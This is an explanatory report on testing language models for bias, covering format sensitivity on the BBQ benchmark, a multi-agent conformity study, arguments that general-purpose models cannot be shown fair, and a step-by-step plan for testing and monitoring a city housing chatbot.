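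Changing the format of BBQ questions can substantially change a model's bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. On questions about sexual orientation that contain enough information to answer, the score of GLM 4.7 Flash, an open-weight model, ranged from −0.145 to 0.005 depending on the format. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were steadier in that their most and least biased scores did not have opposite signs in any BBQ category. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on age questions without enough information ranged from 0.19 to 0.39, so a tester could double the apparent bias by changing the format. The format also changed the models' ranking, moving some from one end to the other. A buyer comparing two published scores should at least check that both developers used the same format.

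Zhang and colleagues found that rankings based on a single attribute also often change when questions mention more than one. They took existing questions about, for example, a man and a woman, and made them about an Asian man and an Asian woman without changing the right answer. They tested ten models on 479,066 such questions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to recognise biased text about gender, its F1 score was 0.47. Adding "White" to the text lowered the score to 0.35, and adding "Black" raised it to 0.64. Because the questions are artificial, these changes show that the benchmark's conclusions are fragile but don't show how the model treats real people.

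To find a more stable measure, Tang and colleagues then developed MAC-Fairness, which uses benchmark questions to start a conversation between two copies of the same model. They give only one copy an identity, such as "You are a Black physician". Both copies answer the question, read each other's answers and answer again. The researchers record how often a copy that disagreed switches to the other's answer, then compare this rate between identities.

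The study covered 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models, using questions from BBQ, Difference-Awareness and a third benchmark, Discrim-Eval. It tested six identities on each model, making 48 combinations. In 10 of these, the identity had a statistically significant effect on all three benchmarks. In all 10, mostly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models, the copy of the model with an identity changed its answer less often than a copy without one. In six comparisons between identities, copies with the identity "Black", "Older" or "Female" changed their answers less often than copies with the identity "White", "Young" or "Male".

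The researchers also varied the information that the copy without an identity had about the other copy. GLM 4.7 Flash was more likely to adopt the other copy's answer if the information described that copy as Black rather than White. This also held in all three question sets.

So some behaviour carries over from one set of questions to another, contrary to the view that every result is specific to its setting. But most combinations of model and identity showed no effect that was significant in all three sets. Tang and colleagues also used only one question format for the conversations, so they did not test whether the behaviour would persist under the format changes that altered the benchmark scores. It is also unclear what harm, if any, a user would suffer because a model sticks to its answer. A team building a product in which several AI agents discuss a case, such as an insurance claim,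 would have the most reason to run this kind of test.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish that a general-purpose language model is fair in general, because fairness depends on context. The usual definitions of fairness need a particular decision, a set of groups and an outcome to compare. A hiring tool has all three, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and the people affected and the meaning of a good outcome differ between them. Nobody can check every combination of use, population and attribute. Developers also can't simply remove information about protected attributes, because it appears throughout the training text.

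Anthis and colleagues' argument is about what is feasible, and is not a mathematical proof like Chouldechova's result on error rates. It is persuasive against a developer who advertises a model as "fair" without naming a use. But a company may still be able to make its complaint-summarising tool acceptably fair, because that tool has one main task and a known set of users. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing in specific contexts.

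General tests are still useful because they can find faults that make a model unsuitable for some uses, even though testing a few uses can't prove that the model is fair everywhere. For example, Flash-Lite's toxic responses to provoking prompts are a good reason not to use it in a public chatbot without further safeguards. A team can use a general benchmark to reject models or decide what to test first, but it would still need to run its own test before approving one.

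### Testing an open-ended chatbot

The argument is hardest to escape for a public chatbot, because users can type anything and the team can't sample their prompts before launch. Bouchard's suggestion for such products is to monitor individual responses once people are using them. A team can also do a good deal beforehand. Suppose a city plans a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing support:

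1. **Decide which differences are legitimate.** Advice may depend on a resident's income or disability if the benefit rules do. It should not be less complete because the resident has a foreign name or writes in imperfect English.

2. **Build a provisional set of prompts.** The team can start from old emails, call records and website searches, then ask residents from groups at risk to try an early version. It should add hostile and provoking prompts as a separate set. Since nobody knows yet how common these will be, the team should report the results for each set separately and calculate the total for several possible mixtures.

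3. **Make pairs with indirect cues.** Some pairs should differ in an explicit statement, such as "I am a single mother". Others should differ in a name, a dialect or a religious phrase. For comparison, the team should also run identical prompts twice and make some irrelevant edits, such as replacing one name with another from the same group.

4. **Test the whole product.** The test should include the instructions, documents and filters that the finished chatbot will use. Because small changes of format can alter a model's answers, the team should ask the important questions in several wordings. It should also test conversations of several turns, with people or another language model playing the resident.

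5. **Score what residents need.** Toxicity will probably be rare in housing advice. A more likely harm is that the chatbot leaves out a benefit when the resident writes in a particular dialect. Housing staff can list the facts that a correct answer must contain, and the team can then compare the share of complete answers in each group.

6. **Launch to a small share of residents.** A clean test leaves more room for harm than it may seem. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 responses and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number read. At 100,000 responses a day, that would be 100 harmful responses daily.

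7. **Monitor responses and check the monitor.** An automatic classifier can block a response or send it to a person. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With 100 harmful responses in 100,000, it would flag 90 of them along with 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. If those false alarms fall mostly on residents who mention their race or religion, the filter itself gives them worse service. The team should therefore compare false alarms across groups and have people read some unflagged responses too.

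8. **Replace the provisional prompts with real ones.** As far as privacy law allows, the team should keep a random sample of real prompts, make pairs from them and run these outside the live service. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, the city changes the chatbot's instructions or residents start asking about something new. Someone also needs the authority to switch off a topic, such as eviction advice, and send residents to a member of staff until the team has fixed the problem.
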